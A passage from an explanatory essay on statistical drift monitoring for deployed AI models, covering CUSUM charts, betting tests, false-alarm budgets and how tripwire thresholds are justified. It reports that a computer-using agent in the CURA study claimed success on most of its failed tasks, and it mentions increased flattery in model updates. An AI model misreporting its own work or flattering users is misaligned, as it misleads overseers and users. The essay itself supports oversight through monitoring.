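Changing the limit can shorten the delay or make false alarms rarer, but not both. Lowering it to 19 failures cuts the delay to 5.6 days but produces a false alarm every 151 days. Raising it to 21 reduces false alarms to one every 710 days but lengthens the delay to 12.5 days. The limit can't be adjusted more finely because failures come in whole numbers.

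The chart is slow to detect drift because it uses only one day's result at a time. The chance that a healthy model has 17 or more failures on each of three given consecutive days is about 1 in 59,000, yet three days of 17 failures wouldn't trigger the alarm. A 1956 handbook from the manufacturer Western Electric popularized extra rules for flagging suspicious patterns within the limits. These rules catch more drift, but each one adds false alarms.

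### Adding up the evidence

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a chart that accumulates evidence from day to day, now called the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. It starts from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a day's result would be with drift and without it. For a day with x failures in 500 questions, the logarithm of the ratio is

x ln(0.03/0.02) + (500 − x) ln(0.97/0.98) ≈ 0.416x − 5.13.

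This is positive when x is above 12.3, so a day with 13 or more failures is evidence of drift and a day with 12 or fewer is evidence against it. Dividing by 0.416 turns the evidence into a number of failures, x − 12.3. The chart adds this to a running total S and never lets the total fall below zero:

S = max(0, S + failures − 12.3).

On average, S falls by 2.3 a day when the model is healthy and rises by 2.7 a day when it fails 3% of questions. The floor at zero keeps earlier good results from delaying the detection of later drift. Without it, 100 healthy days would take S to about −230, and a drifted model would need 85 days to bring it back to zero.

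Here is one possible week, with an alarm threshold of 10:

| Day | Failures | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 15 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 13 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 17 | 11.8 |

The alarm goes off on day 7, although no day came near 20 failures. The chart also shows roughly when the drift began, just after S was last at zero, so the operator would look for an update or a configuration change around day 4.

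### Setting the threshold

To compare the two charts fairly, the CUSUM chart needs a threshold that gives about the same rate of false alarms. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use a convenient approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

mean time between false alarms ≈ (e^(2Kb) − 2Kb − 1) / (2K²).

K is the number of standard deviations by which the healthy average falls below 12.3, or 2.3/3.13 ≈ 0.73. The quantity b is the threshold, also in standard deviations, plus 1.166. A mean time of 320 days to a false alarm requires a threshold of about 2.8 standard deviations, or roughly 9 failures. The matching formula for a drifted model gives a delay of about 4 days.

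The approximation assumes that daily counts follow a bell curve, but counts of rare failures have a longer upper tail. Under the actual distribution of counts, a threshold of 9 gives a false alarm about every 206 days. The operator needs a threshold of 10, which gives a false alarm about every 310 days and a delay of about 4.5 days. This delay is still only slightly more than half that of the daily chart.

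| Chart | Threshold | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily count | 19 | 151 | 5.6 |
| Daily count | 20 | 320 | 8.2 |
| Daily count | 21 | 710 | 12.5 |
| CUSUM | 9 | 206 | 4.1 |
| CUSUM | 10 | 310 | 4.5 |
| CUSUM | 12 | about 700 | about 5.2 |

Making false alarms rarer also adds much less delay with the CUSUM chart than with the daily chart. Going from about 300 days between false alarms to about 700 adds more than four days of delay to the daily chart, but less than one to the CUSUM chart. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the general reason, which is that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the CUSUM threshold, while the delay grows only linearly. In this example, each extra failure in the threshold multiplies the time between false alarms by about 1.5 and adds 0.4 days of delay.

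The CUSUM chart's advantage depends on the size of the shift. If the failure rate rises only to 2.5%, the daily chart takes about 35 days to fire and the CUSUM chart about two weeks. If it jumps to 6%, the daily chart fires on the first day 98% of the time, compared with 92% for the CUSUM chart. An operator concerned about both gradual drift and sudden, large shifts can run the two charts together, with slightly higher thresholds to limit the combined false alarm rate.

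### Why CUSUM is hard to beat

Page devised the chart by intuition, and proof that it was optimal came later. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging alarm rules by their average delay in the worst case, when the shift begins at the least favorable moment after the least favorable earlier results. For a CUSUM chart, this happens when S is zero, so the 4.5 days in the example are the worst case. If S is 5 when the drift begins, the alarm will usually come sooner.

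Lorden showed that when the mean time between false alarms is very long, no rule can do meaningfully better than CUSUM by this measure. As *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts, George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal, meaning that no other rule with the same mean time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) sets out the proof's strict assumptions. The observations must be independent, the shift must be sudden and lasting, and the operator must know the distribution of results before and after it. For the assistant, the chart is therefore optimal for a jump from exactly 2% to exactly 3%. A gradual rise doesn't meet these assumptions, though the chart will usually detect it eventually.

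Operators rarely know in advance how bad the drift will be. One solution is to calculate the evidence for every plausible failure rate and use the largest value. This takes more computing, because the operator generally can't update a single running total and has to go back over earlier days. Another is to chart a weighted average of the results from all past days, giving recent days the most weight. This doesn't require guessing the drifted rate, but it is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

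Even an optimal chart will eventually give a false alarm on a model that never changes. Tests by betting can instead limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm.

### A trial on clinical risk models

In the assistant example, we know the failure rates exactly. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a CUSUM chart under messier conditions, on models that predict medical risks for simulated patients. The chart tracked the gap in error rates between patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid (the US public program for people with low incomes) and patients with commercial insurance. Each reading covered 1,200 patients. After eight readings to set the baseline and twelve more with no change, they made the model miss more and more high-risk patients in the disadvantaged group.

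They ran 48 trials, covering 16 diseases and three simulated groups of patients, with thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations.

| Threshold | Shifts detected | Mean delay when detected | False alarms | Readings per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 SD | 41 of 48 | 1.5 readings | 59 | 10 |
| 6 SD | 40 of 48 | 2.5 readings | 27 | 21 |
| 8 SD | 38 of 48 | 2.9 readings | 11 | 52 |

A higher threshold cut false alarms by more than 80%, but the chart detected three fewer shifts. The average delays are too low because they leave out the shifts that the chart missed, including any missed because of a stricter threshold, even though those shifts had the longest delays.

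The time between false alarms is also uncertain. At 6 standard deviations, the 27 false alarms came from only 5 of the 48 trials, so many were probably repeats in which S stayed above the threshold for several readings. Counting only the first false alarm in each trial gives about one per 110 readings instead of one per 21. An engineer who resets the chart after each alarm would waste about five times as much work at one per 21 as at one per 110.

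The alarm's errors depended far more on the group of patients than on the disease. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one simulated group, and 7 of the 8 missed shifts came from another. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population can fail on another, and they recommend recalibrating it whenever the population changes. The short baseline may be part of the problem, since a standard deviation estimated from eight readings is typically off by about a quarter.

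### Catching a hallucination as it starts

A chart can also monitor a single reply. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the first made-up token in a reply as the start of a shift and counts the tokens until the alarm. The test used 2,700 replies, 943 of which contained text that human annotators had marked as hallucinated. Each detector gave a false alarm about once per 100 correct tokens.

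| Detector | Mean delay when detected | Share of onsets detected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Neural network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The CUSUM detector was the fastest when it caught a hallucination, but it missed three-quarters of them. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay to the end of the reply, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. About two-thirds of the improvement over the linear score came from scoring each token better, and about a quarter came from adding up evidence across tokens. For an operator with a limited budget, this suggests improving the daily measurement before refining the chart.

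Stricter limits on false alarms made the CUSUM detector slower, as expected, with the delay rising from 9.0 tokens at one false alarm per 50 tokens to 13.3 at one per 200. But the share of onsets it detected also rose, from 19% to 32%, probably because each reply allows only one alarm, so a false alarm early in a reply prevents the detector from catching the real onset.

Itkin compares these delays with a theoretical minimum:

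shortest delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) / evidence per observation.

With an estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token, this gives ln(100)/3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens. The formula is exact only when false alarms are extremely rare, so this result is a rough guide rather than the hard floor Itkin calls it. For example, the assistant's 500 questions provide about 1.1 units of evidence a day, which gives a minimum of 5.2 days, but the CUSUM chart needs only 4.5. The best detector still took far more than 1.3 tokens, mainly because its score captured less than a quarter of the estimated evidence.

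### Days that are not independent

All the figures for the assistant assume that each day's count is independent of the others. Xie warns that this is hard to justify for interactions with a deployed model, because users adapt to earlier replies and tools create feedback loops. Fresh test questions avoid much of this dependence, but they still go through the same servers and judge, and a change in either may affect the counts for several days.

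Suppose a healthy assistant fails 1.5% of questions on quiet days and 2.5% on busy days, with equal numbers of each. The average is still 2%, but the daily chart now gives a false alarm about every 69 days instead of every 320. The CUSUM chart is affected most when busy days come in a row, because it adds up the excess failures. In a busy month, it would go off after about two weeks on average. Users would really get more failures that month, but rolling back the model wouldn't help.

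If the operator knows the cause, the best remedy is to account for it by comparing each busy day with 12.5 expected failures and each quiet day with 7.5. If the cause is unknown, the operator can predict each day's count from the days before and chart the difference between the actual and predicted counts. Xie and colleagues describe a CUSUM chart of this kind, which uses the probability of each result given all earlier ones and is close to optimal under certain conditions when false alarms are rare. In a simple version, the predictions soon adjust to a lasting shift and make it look smaller.

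The operator can also leave the chart unchanged and raise the threshold. To set it, the operator can cut a long healthy record into blocks of a week or more, join randomly chosen blocks into artificial histories, and find the value that gives the desired time between false alarms in those histories. Blocks this long preserve most of the dependence between neighboring days.

Formulas are a poor substitute for such a test. In Itkin's study, the scores of neighboring tokens had a correlation of 0.94. The actual delay was 11.5 tokens, but a formula that ignored the correlation predicted 5.9, and a standard correction for the correlation predicted about 126.

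### A baseline from too few days

The charts also assume that the operator knows the healthy failure rate. If the operator estimates this rate from ten days of testing, the standard error is about 1 failure a day. Suppose the ten days averaged 10 failures a day but the true average is 11. The daily chart will then give a false alarm about every 117 days instead of every 320, and the CUSUM chart about every two months instead of every ten months.

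Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found that error in the estimated baseline average matters even when the baseline is large. They designed a CUSUM chart to run for 100 observations between false alarms, but the actual number still varied substantially when they estimated the average from 1,000 past observations.

They account for this uncertainty by raising the threshold. They simulate many baselines of the same size from the estimated healthy distribution, calculate how far each one's threshold would have been from the right value, and raise the real threshold enough to cover 90% of those errors. The operator can then be about 90% confident that false alarms will be no more frequent than planned, though detection will be modestly slower. Correcting only the average time between false alarms doesn't work, because a few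 charts with extremely long runs can make the average look acceptable even when many others fire too often.

Overestimating the healthy rate causes the opposite problem. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, simulated a rise in failures from 10% to 30% and gave a CUSUM chart rates that were each 10 points too high. The average delay grew from 19 observations to 71. For a rise from 10% to 20%, it grew from 44 to 497, about as long as the chart would normally run between false alarms, because the chart's assumed healthy rate was already 20%.

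Ross and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a known healthy rate. It splits the record at every possible date, compares the failures before and after each split, and raises an alarm if the largest difference is too great to be chance. When the failure rate rose from 10% to 30% after 300 observations, the method took 21 more to detect the change, almost as few as a correctly designed CUSUM chart. When the rise came after only 50 observations, it took 42. When failures are very rare, the method raises false alarms less often than intended. At a failure rate of 1%, a version designed to give one every 500 observations gave one every 971.

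Unlike most factories, a language model's operator can take many more baseline measurements before monitoring begins. With 50,000 baseline questions, the standard error falls to about 0.3 failures a day. The questions are best spread over several weeks, because a single large batch would not show how much the results vary from day to day.

### Twenty charts at once

Most operators will want to monitor more than one behavior. An operator who runs 20 independent CUSUM charts like the one above, each with a false alarm every 310 days, will get a false alarm about every 16 days. Engineers who investigate that often and find nothing may stop taking alarms seriously.

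The simplest remedy is to raise every threshold until the charts together give a false alarm only about once every 310 days. Each chart must then average about 6,200 days between false alarms. This raises the CUSUM threshold from 10 to a little over 17 and the delay from 4.5 days to about 7. The same correction is impractical for the daily chart because raising its limit to 24 failures would increase its delay from 8 days to 56.

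The operator can also keep the lower thresholds and respond to each alarm by running a second test with more questions. A test with the 1,750 questions needed to distinguish 3% from a well-established 2% would identify most false alarms without an engineer's involvement. A tripwire needs either the higher thresholds or a rule that the second test must confirm the drift before the tripwire triggers.

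Some updates change several behaviors slightly, and the operator can detect these sooner by combining the charts. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes tests that add up the evidence within each group of data streams that might have changed together, then use the strongest total. With 20 charts there are more than a million possible groups, and searching all of them would create many more chances for a false alarm. The operator should therefore list a few plausible groups in advance, such as all the charts for medical questions.

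## Tests that stay valid however often they are checked

An operator who doesn't use a control chart might run an ordinary significance test every day and act on the first significant result. A 5% test gives a false alarm on an unchanged model one time in twenty, but that figure applies to a single test. If each daily test uses only that day's questions, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is

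1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 40% after 10 days, 64% after 20 and 95% after 60.

Pooling all the results so far slows the growth in false alarms but does not stop it. Each day's total overlaps heavily with the previous day's, so with equal daily batches the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 tests, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on the experiments companies run to compare versions of a website, this chance can reach 100% if testing continues long enough.

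In 1954, the statistician Francis Anscombe called the practice of collecting data until a result is significant "sampling to a foregone conclusion". It remains common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

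*Who Drifted* (2026), which studies how to tell drift in a system from drift in its judge, measured the false alarms caused by repeated checking. An uncorrected 5% test, repeated after every observation, gave false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% from another. On streams with real drift, it raised the alarm before the drift began in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second. A test based on betting kept false alarms within its limit on the same data.

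### Betting that something has changed

A hypothetical bettor starts with $1 and bets on each new result at odds that would be fair if the model hadn't changed. Each result multiplies the bettor's money by some factor, and the bettor stakes the new total on the next result. If the model hasn't changed, no betting strategy can raise the expected total above $1, so a large total is evidence that the model has changed.

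Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, turns this into a test. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% test, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. If the bettor stops on reaching 20, the expected final wealth is at least 20 times the chance of getting there. Because the bets are fair, expected wealth can't exceed 1, so that chance is at most 1/20, or 5%.

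The chance of a false alarm at any point in the test won't exceed 5%, even if the operator checks after every question, stops early, or keeps going after a disappointing week.

Suppose the old and new versions of the invented assistant answer the same questions, and the bettor expects the new one to be worse:

| Outcome on a question | Wealth is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Only the new version fails | 1.4 |
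| Only the old version fails | 0.6 |
| Both fail or both succeed | 1 |

If the update made no difference on average, the first two outcomes are equally likely and the bet is fair, because ½ × 1.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 1. After eight failures by the new version alone and none by the old alone, wealth is 1.4⁸ ≈ 14.8. A ninth raises it to 20.7 and triggers the alarm. One failure by the old version alone would raise the number needed from 9 to 11, and three would raise it to 14.

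A test that can be checked at any time needs more evidence to raise an alarm than one with a fixed stopping point. If the operator had decided in advance to stop after exactly five such flips, five failures by the new version alone would have been enough, since an unchanged model has only a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of producing that result.

### How much to bet

A bettor can also lose money on a model that has drifted. Suppose the new version fails 3% of questions, the old one fails 2%, and they rarely fail the same one. On a typical day of 500 questions, the new version alone fails 15 and the old alone fails 10. The bets above multiply wealth by

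1.4¹⁵ × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.94,

so the bettor slowly goes broke. With smaller bets, whose multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8, wealth grows by a factor of about 1.65 a day and reaches 20 in about six days.

Those smaller bets are the best for this drift. Their multipliers are the ratios 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5, because the new version is responsible for 60% of the flips, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. Ramdas and colleagues explain that such likelihood ratios, which a CUSUM chart also accumulates, make the logarithm of wealth grow fastest on average. Multipliers of 2 and 0 would also be fair, but the bettor would lose everything the first time only the old version failed, and could not recover whatever the later evidence.

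Operators rarely know in advance how bad a drift will be, so they can either divide the initial wealth among bets of several sizes or use earlier results to choose the size of the next bet. The test stays valid either way, as long as they fix each bet before seeing its result.

Betting tests are also easy to combine. The average wealth of several bettors is itself the wealth of a fair bettor, even if their results are correlated. An operator who monitors 20 behaviors can therefore raise an alarm when the average wealth reaches 20. If only one behavior has drifted, its bettor's wealth has to reach about 400, which takes about twice as long as reaching 20.

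### An audit with a tolerance

Richter and colleagues built their audit on this idea, with the null hypothesis that the distance between the old and new behavior distributions is at most the tolerance, ε. For each prompt, the judge scores a reply from each version, and the bettor's wealth is multiplied by the betting score:

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε.

Here φ is a small neural network that turns a judge's score into a number between −½ and ½. The audit trains φ on earlier batches to tell the two versions apart, then bets on the next batch. *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing* (2023) introduced the method without a tolerance. The pass-or-fail bet above is a simple case in which ε is 0 and φ is −0.4 for a failure and 0 for a success.

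The distance is the largest average value of φ(old score) − φ(new score) that any permitted network can achieve. Dividing by e^ε, where ε is the tolerance, takes a fixed fraction of the bettor's wealth on every prompt. If the true distance is within the tolerance, the expected betting score is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the bettor can't expect to profit from a tolerated change. At a tolerance of 0.0038, the division removes about a third of the bettor's wealth every 100 prompts.

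The main experiments measured translation quality and toxicity. A program scored toxicity by estimating what share of readers would find a reply toxic. All the experiments used a 5% limit on false alarms.

| Comparison | Tolerance | Prompts per test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B against versions trained on unsafe replies | 0 | Up to 2,000 | Detected in almost 80% of 48 tests, even for the versions closest to the original |
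| Three models, each against itself | 0 | Up to 4,000 | False alarms in fewer than 5% of tests |
| Llama 3 8B against five versions trained on unrelated tasks | 0.0038 | Up to 4,000 | All five detected in every one of 24 tests |
| Translations by Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B | 0.0072 | 100 | Detected in nearly all of 32 tests |

The third comparison shows why a company might want such an audit. One of the five versions, which had learned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

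Richter and colleagues also repeated an ordinary test after every 25 prompts, to show that this produces too many false alarms. The repeated test gave false alarms in 2 of 24 runs for each of two models and in none for the third, while the betting test gave one in 1 of 24 runs for one model and in none for the others. These counts are too small to tell the methods apart. The case for the betting test therefore depends on the proof, and *Who Drifted* gives much stronger evidence that repeating an ordinary test causes too many false alarms.

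The fee can prevent the audit from detecting a drift in rare failures. For pass-or-fail scores, the distance is at most the change in the failure rate, so a rise from 2% to 3% gives a distance of up to 0.01, well above a tolerance of 0.0038. But even the best bets on this drift increase the bettor's wealth by only about 0.1% per question, and the fee takes 0.38%. The wealth would shrink, and the audit would almost certainly never raise an alarm. The proof that the audit eventually detects every change beyond the tolerance assumes that wealth grows for every such change, which isn't true here.

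Charging a smaller fee on a smaller bet would solve this. Let the difference be 1 when only the new version fails, −1 when only the old one fails, and 0 otherwise. The operator can then multiply wealth by

1 + 0.125 × (difference − 0.0038)

after each question. This bet is still unprofitable on average if failures have risen by no more than 0.38 percentage points, and it would detect the rise from 2% to 3% in about 15 days.

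### Where 0.0038 and 0.0072 came from

The tolerance of 0.0038 is the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. Richter and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2, restricted token choice more tightly, and allowed replies of 250 tokens instead of 100. They chose settings that were realistic but different enough to change the model's behavior. An auditor who accepts that much variation from a settings change could reasonably accept it from an update too.

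For translation, the tolerance of 0.0072 is the distance between Llama 3's results with a plain prompt and with a prompt that includes examples. Examples helped the larger Llama 3 70B much more, so the same rule set its tolerance at 0.0604, over eight times as high, though nothing suggests that its users would accept eight times as much change. With that tolerance, ten tests of up to 600 prompts found no significant difference between Llama 3 70B and Aya 23 35B, although Aya's average translation score was about 55% higher (0.123 against 0.079).

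The estimates also depend on how much data is used. For two of the versions trained on unsafe replies, the estimated distance from the original was still rising when the researchers ran out of prompts. They therefore based their tolerances on roughly as much data as the audit would use. This makes sense for that audit, but it means that 0.0038 has no fixed meaning elsewhere.

Neither number is a good measure of harm. The distance doesn't distinguish improvement from decline, and in the translation test the audit correctly raised an alarm about a better translator. It also doesn't reflect severity, so with pass-or-fail scores, an extra 0.4% of rude replies and an extra 0.4% of dangerous medical doses would count equally. If raising the temperature makes replies more toxic, a tolerance based on that change allows an update to increase toxicity by as much. Such tolerances help operators ignore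 changes no larger than those they already make without concern, but they don't show that those changes are safe.

### Thresholds calibrated on healthy runs

An operator can also set a threshold from records of runs that went well. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) did this for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success in 64 of those failures, so its own reports were a poor warning of failure.

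CURA watches for signs of trouble at each step, such as unusually long output, screens that stop changing and phrases like "going in circles". It combines them into a CUSUM score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Setting that threshold requires no examples of failure. Kumar and colleagues used successful runs that they had kept out of the rest of the system's training. They started with a very strict threshold and loosened it step by step, using the held-out runs to check each time that they could still be 95% confident the false alarm rate was within the limit. They kept the last threshold that passed.

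| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs that raised an alarm | Failures caught | Median steps left when caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 |

Tightening the false alarm limit from 20% to 5% more than halved the share of failures caught. The strictest threshold left the most steps to spare, probably because only long, obviously troubled runs reached it. In 200 random re-splits of the data, the false alarm rate on new successful runs exceeded the limit 2.0% of the time at the 5% setting, 4.5% at 10% and 6.5% at 20%, roughly in line with the 5% the method allows. Kumar and colleagues also tried a betting version, which kept false alarms to 9.7% under a 10% limit but caught fewer failures.

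The guarantee covers only false alarms. CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks that used several applications but none of the five on document and media-player tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently with the wrong result. At a threshold with a false alarm rate of about 10%, stopping the agent at every alarm would have cut the share of tasks fully solved from 80% to 72%.

A calibrated threshold can also stop working after an update. When a stronger model took over the planning, CURA's false alarm rate tripled at the same threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar failure in monitors that read an agent's activations. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7 to 20.0% on new tasks, an excess that would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the new tasks had resembled the old ones. An operator using this method to detect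 drift therefore can't tell from an alarm alone whether the new version is failing or just working differently.

Gao calculates that certifying a 5% limit on false alarms with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent healthy runs. With 59, the operator can set the threshold at the highest score among them, because the chance that none falls in the top 5% of healthy scores is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. With fewer than 59 runs, no finite threshold meets this standard. A 10% limit takes at least 29 runs.

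CURA's false-alarm limit applies to each run separately, so an operator with 500 healthy runs a day could get 50 false alarms under a 10% limit. The operator would need another rule, such as a control chart of daily alarm counts, to decide whether the model as a whole had drifted.

### A false alarm ever, or a false alarm every so often

A betting test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is stricter than a control chart's limit on how often false alarms occur. This stricter limit slows detection when the model stays healthy for a long time before drifting. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, and ten flips in each direction on a typical healthy day, the bettor loses about a third of their wealth every day. After 30 healthy days almost nothing is left, and the bettor needs about 30 days of drift, instead of six, to reach a wealth of 20.

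*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) keeps the strict guarantee with less delay by reserving part of the initial wealth for a new bet at every possible starting date. These amounts must shrink over time so that they total no more than 1, but the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the length of the healthy period.

Under the looser promise, the operator can start a new bettor every day with a full wealth of 1. This method, which *E-detectors* (2022) credits to Gary Lorden, raises an alarm when any bettor's wealth reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 310, the average time between false alarms is at least 310 days. The table gives approximate delays in detecting the rise from 2% to 3%.

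| Rule | Promise for an unchanged model | Drift from the first day | After 30 healthy days | After a healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bettor, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm | 6 days | 30 days | 300 days |
| Wealth spread over starting dates, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm | 7 days | 20 days | 26 days |
| A new bettor every day, threshold 310 | At least 310 days between false alarms on average | 11 days | 11 days | 11 days |

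The strict promise has another drawback when the operator has no old version to compare with and doesn't know the healthy failure rate. The test must then have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm on a model that has always failed 3% of questions. A model that drifts to 3% early on produces much the same results, so the test may never detect the drift. Saha and Ramdas show that this makes the average detection delay infinite.

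An alarm rule can have a long average time between false alarms and still often raise one early. A rule that fires on the first day half the time and otherwise waits 619 days also averages 310 days. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that alarm rules built from bets, including the daily bettors above, can't concentrate false alarms at the start like this. With a threshold of 310, the chance of a false alarm within t days is at most t/310, or about 10% in the first month.

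The strict guarantee on false alarms suits a decision about a single update, where the comparison starts on release day and ends when the operator accepts the new version. For monitoring without an end date, a control chart will usually detect drift faster. The guarantee covers each test separately, so an operator who starts a new 5% test for each of 20 harmless updates a year could still average one false alarm a year.

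## What can justify a threshold

A control chart needs a target, such as 310 days between false alarms, and a betting test needs a limit, such as a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Statistics can't determine these numbers. A rough choice is good enough for an alarm, but users who lose access to the assistant when a tripwire fires can reasonably ask why its threshold is set where it is.

An operator could justify a threshold based on how many needless halts it can tolerate, how much variation it already accepts, how serious each kind of mistake would be, or a limit on harm.

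### A budget for false alarms

The argument from a false-alarm budget runs as follows:

1. Any rule that can halt a drifted model will sometimes halt a healthy one.
2. The operator can bear only so many needless halts, such as one every two years.
3. Among the rules that stay within this budget, the operator should use the one that detects drift soonest.
4. Therefore, the threshold should be the lowest one that stays within the budget.

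If the operator of the invented assistant allows one needless halt every two years, the threshold on the assistant's CUSUM chart is about 12 failures. With that threshold, the chart detects a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% in about five days. The operator can check the rate of needless halts against records of a healthy model and doesn't have to estimate any harm.

Clinical trials have the most developed version of this argument. Researchers comparing two treatments want to stop early if one is clearly worse. *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996) explains that stopping early reduces participants' exposure to the worse treatment. But checking the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false result, as it does in daily monitoring.

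In 1979 O’Brien and Fleming proposed a way to share a fixed error rate among several looks. The researchers decide in advance how many times they will look and how many patients they will add between looks. For five equally spaced looks and a 5% chance of a false result overall, the trial stops at look k if the difference between treatments exceeds

2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors.

An earlier method, proposed by Stuart Pocock in 1977, uses the same limit at every look.

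| Look | O'Brien–Fleming limit | Pocock limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 2.41 |

The strict early limits guard against stopping because of a random fluctuation, according to the encyclopedia article *O'Brien–Fleming boundary*, and the final limit is close to the 1.96 used in an ordinary test. O'Brien and Fleming found that their procedure was about as likely to detect a real difference as a single test at the end.

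*Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) removed the need to fix the number of looks at the data in advance. Trial researchers instead choose a function that sets how much of the 5% false-positive rate they may use up by each point in the trial. The early end of the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which had used the O'Brien–Fleming limits, prompted this method.

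An operator could test an update the same way, giving the old and new versions 3,500 questions each per week and comparing the running totals weekly for five weeks. If the new version fails 3% of questions and the old one 2%, the expected difference after one week is 2.7 standard errors. Pocock's limit would stop the new version that week about 60% of the time, and O'Brien and Fleming's limit only about 3% of the time. By the second week, O'Brien and Fleming's limit would have stopped it about 70% of the time.

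Both rules use the same 5% false-alarm budget, so the operator can't choose between them on that basis. The choice depends on how much harm another week with the new version would do, which the budget doesn't measure.

An operator can use a false-alarm budget to calculate the detection delay, then decide whether users can bear it. If they can't, the operator can ask the model more questions each day. Doubling the number would roughly halve the delay without adding false alarms. This is a good way to plan a test, but deciding how long a delay users can bear requires a view about harm. A false-alarm budget is therefore enough to justify an alarm but not a tripwire.

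### Variation already accepted

Another defense starts from what the operator already puts up with:

1. The operator accepts differences of a certain size, such as those between two sampling settings.
2. If a difference is acceptable from one cause, an equally large difference of the same kind is acceptable from another.
3. Therefore, drift up to that size is acceptable and shouldn't trigger a halt.

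The tolerances that Richter and colleagues took from changes in settings and prompts rest on this argument, whose appeal is consistency.

European rules for the largest AI models use a similar idea. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) normally requires a developer to give outside evaluators free access to its model. A developer is exempt if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but it must justify the comparison.

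The first premise is weak because people may have tolerated a difference without examining it. OpenAI had no threshold for sycophancy before April 2025. If earlier updates to GPT-4o had each made it a little more flattering, their release would have been evidence only that nobody was measuring flattery. An operator could also be consistent by no longer tolerating the earlier difference. On learning that a higher temperature makes replies more toxic, for example, the operator might restrict the temperature.

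The choice of comparison also causes trouble. Many AI developers judge a model by its "marginal risk", meaning how much risk it adds to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different baselines, including human performance, and that this inconsistency causes problems. If each developer used the riskiest model already on sale as its baseline, every release could add a little risk and still look acceptable, as in biocreep. One of the tests for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* avoids this by using a baseline that stays fixed as models improve. It measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021.

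The argument from accepted variation is much stronger if it counts only variation that somebody measured and approved with the possible harm in mind. But it then depends on that earlier approval, which needed its own justification. Accepted variation is more useful for ruling out thresholds that are too low. If servers that are working properly differ from one another by half a percentage point, a tripwire set at 0.3 points would keep halting a model that hadn't changed.

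### The balance of costs

Decision theory puts both kinds of mistake into one calculation:

1. Halting a healthy model has a cost, C(false halt), and leaving a harmfully drifted model running has another, C(miss).
2. Given a probability p that the model has drifted harmfully, the expected cost of halting is (1 − p) × C(false halt), and the expected cost of continuing is p × C(miss).
3. The operator should choose the action with the lower expected cost.
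4. Therefore, the operator should halt the model when

p > C(false halt) / (C(false halt) + C(miss)).

If missing harmful drift is 20 times as bad as a false halt, the operator should halt once the probability of harmful drift exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the operator should halt only if harmful drift is more likely than not.

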